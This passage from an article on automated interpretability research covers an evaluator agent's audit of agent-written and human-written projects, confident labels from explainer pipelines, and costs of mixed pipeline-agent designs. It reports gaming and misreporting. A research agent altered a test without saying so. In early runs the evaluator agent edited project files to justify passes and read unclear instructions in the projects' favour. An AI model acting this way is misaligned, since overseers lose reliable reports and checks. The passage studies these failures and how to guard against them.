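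A system called MechEvalAgent then checked each project's plan, code, data and report. It reran the code, and a fresh session tried to reproduce the results without seeing the report. MechEvalAgent also looked for at least one new model or example on which the finding held. Each check had a yes-or-no answer, and a project had to pass it in all three evaluation runs.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the plan, results and conclusions were consistent with each other. The table gives some examples.

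| Project | Written account | Code and results |
|---|---|---|
| Acronyms (agent) | The circuit's correlation score is 0.66 | The code used only the first 20 examples, and the full dataset gave 0.72 |
| IOI (agent) | The results "strongly support" the proposed circuit | The circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance |
| Unanswerable questions (agent) | The circuit is important | Removing it had 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts |
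| Erasing concepts (human) | The method withstands attacks | The repository contained no code for the attacks |

The agent changed the acronym test without saying so in its report, so a reader couldn't have known. It wasn't hiding a bad number, since the result would have looked better with the full dataset.

Human experts applied the same checklist and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these, missed 20 and flagged another 51. In one project, only a human noticed that an effect of +0.13 came from a single translation task, not the average over all tasks. The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour on an agent's project and about an hour on a human's.

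The full system, which could read and run the code, agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checks. Agreement averaged about 45% for versions that could read only the report or could not run the code. This is a good reason to doubt a critic that sees only an agent's final answer.

The 51 extra failures are less certain. A project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs, so a check that wrongly fails 5% of the time in each run would fail a sound project about 14% of the time. In some disagreements, MechEvalAgent marked repeated blocks of code as redundant and the experts did not. The experts rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but all three were co-authors on the study, and each project had only one reviewer.

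MechEvalAgent had some of the faults it was looking for. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, and it tended to interpret unclear instructions in the project's favour. Bai and colleagues responded by restricting its access to files and tracking every change. They also mention informally that it found more problems without the checklist, but they kept the checklist because they needed results they could compare across projects.

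The agent's projects passed about 75% of the checks, only slightly below the 78.9% for human projects. The clearest gap was in statistics, where 60% of human projects gave adequate measures of uncertainty and none of the agent's did.

### Confident labels

A pipeline can't invent a dataset when it meets a difficult component. Its characteristic error is to write a label anyway. Choi and colleagues show five labels that their explainer wrote for one Llama neuron:

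| Label, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Stability, reliability or questions about quality | 0.08 |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

All five labels are worded with equal confidence. A pipeline that wrote only one label could easily have published a bad one, but the scores make the right choice easy. Scores also reveal uninformative labels. For example, one of Paulo and colleagues' randomly chosen features has a label that begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts". The label scored 0.56 on fuzzing, which is close to guessing, but someone browsing the labels without the scores wouldn't know that.

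Scoring a label doesn't help catch its errors when the test examples miss the same activations as the examples used to write it. Choi and colleagues found neurons with Bible-related labels that also activated on text with no biblical content. The explainer received only the strongest examples, and the score came from 20 strong examples and five random ones, so the non-biblical activations had little chance of affecting the label or the score.

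Designers can add fixed tests to a pipeline, but only for the gaps they know about. EleutherAI checks for features that activate at particular positions in a text regardless of the words, and finds that they make up less than 0.1% of any layer. It also checks for features that respond to a word regardless of context, because an explainer that read only ordinary sentences might describe a context that the feature doesn't need. For this check, software puts an activating word among 19 random tokens, twice for each of up to twenty words, and counts how often the feature still activates.

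A pipeline's errors are easier to predict from a sample than an agent's. Huang and colleagues checked 300 of OpenAI's 1,700 high-scoring labels, and the result was a fair estimate for the full set because one procedure had produced them all. An agent's mistakes vary more from case to case, so a sample gives an average error rate but is less useful for knowing what kind of mistake to look for in the next log.

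### Sending the doubtful cases to an agent

A mixed design would label every feature with an inexpensive fixed pipeline and use an agent only where the labels look doubtful. EleutherAI proposed a version of this in 2024 but didn't test it. In that version, the subject model would explain its own features, software would compare these explanations with the pipeline's labels, and agents like MAIA would investigate the disagreements.

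Labeling and testing 131,072 features costs about $1,700. At HYVE's prices, sending 5% of them (about 6,550) to an agent would add $1,400 to $5,900, while sending all of them would cost $27,000 to $119,000. The results of *Multi-shot AutoInterp* suggest that agents help most with difficult features.

The hard part is deciding which cases are doubtful. A single low score is a poor guide, because much of it depends on which examples the software happened to draw. If ρ is the share of the variation that reflects lasting differences between features, the share for an average of n independent scores is

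nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For detection, van der Ben and colleagues measured a ρ of 0.18 in one model. Averaging ten scores would raise it to 0.69, but ten rounds of detection on the full dictionary would cost about $7,700, more than the agent's work on the doubtful cases. In their other model ρ was 0.07, and ten scores would raise it only to 0.43.

Comparing two labels can miss an error if both explainers read only the strongest examples, because they may agree on the same wrong answer. EleutherAI's plan partly avoids this because a model explaining its own feature doesn't read those examples. A label based on the feature's effect on the output would also provide different evidence. However, it can disagree with a label based on the examples even when both are right, since a feature may respond to one thing and promote another.

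Other systems choose features by their relevance. Before the FeatureExplainer tests anything, a language model reads a feature's strongest examples and promoted tokens and judges whether the feature relates to a topic under study. AnyBottle picks the few dozen features that a classifier needs. These filters save money, but they give a relevant feature with a confidently wrong label no more attention than any other relevant feature.

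To catch confident errors, a mixed design would also have to send the agent some labels that look fine. Auditing 300 randomly chosen labels would cost between about $60 and $270 at HYVE's prices. If the agent found that 20% of them were wrong, and its verdicts were right, the dictionary's true error rate would probably be within five percentage points of 20%. A person would still need to check some of the verdicts, because an agent that misreads its own controls, as Claude Opus 5 did on the Portuguese task, would distort the estimate.
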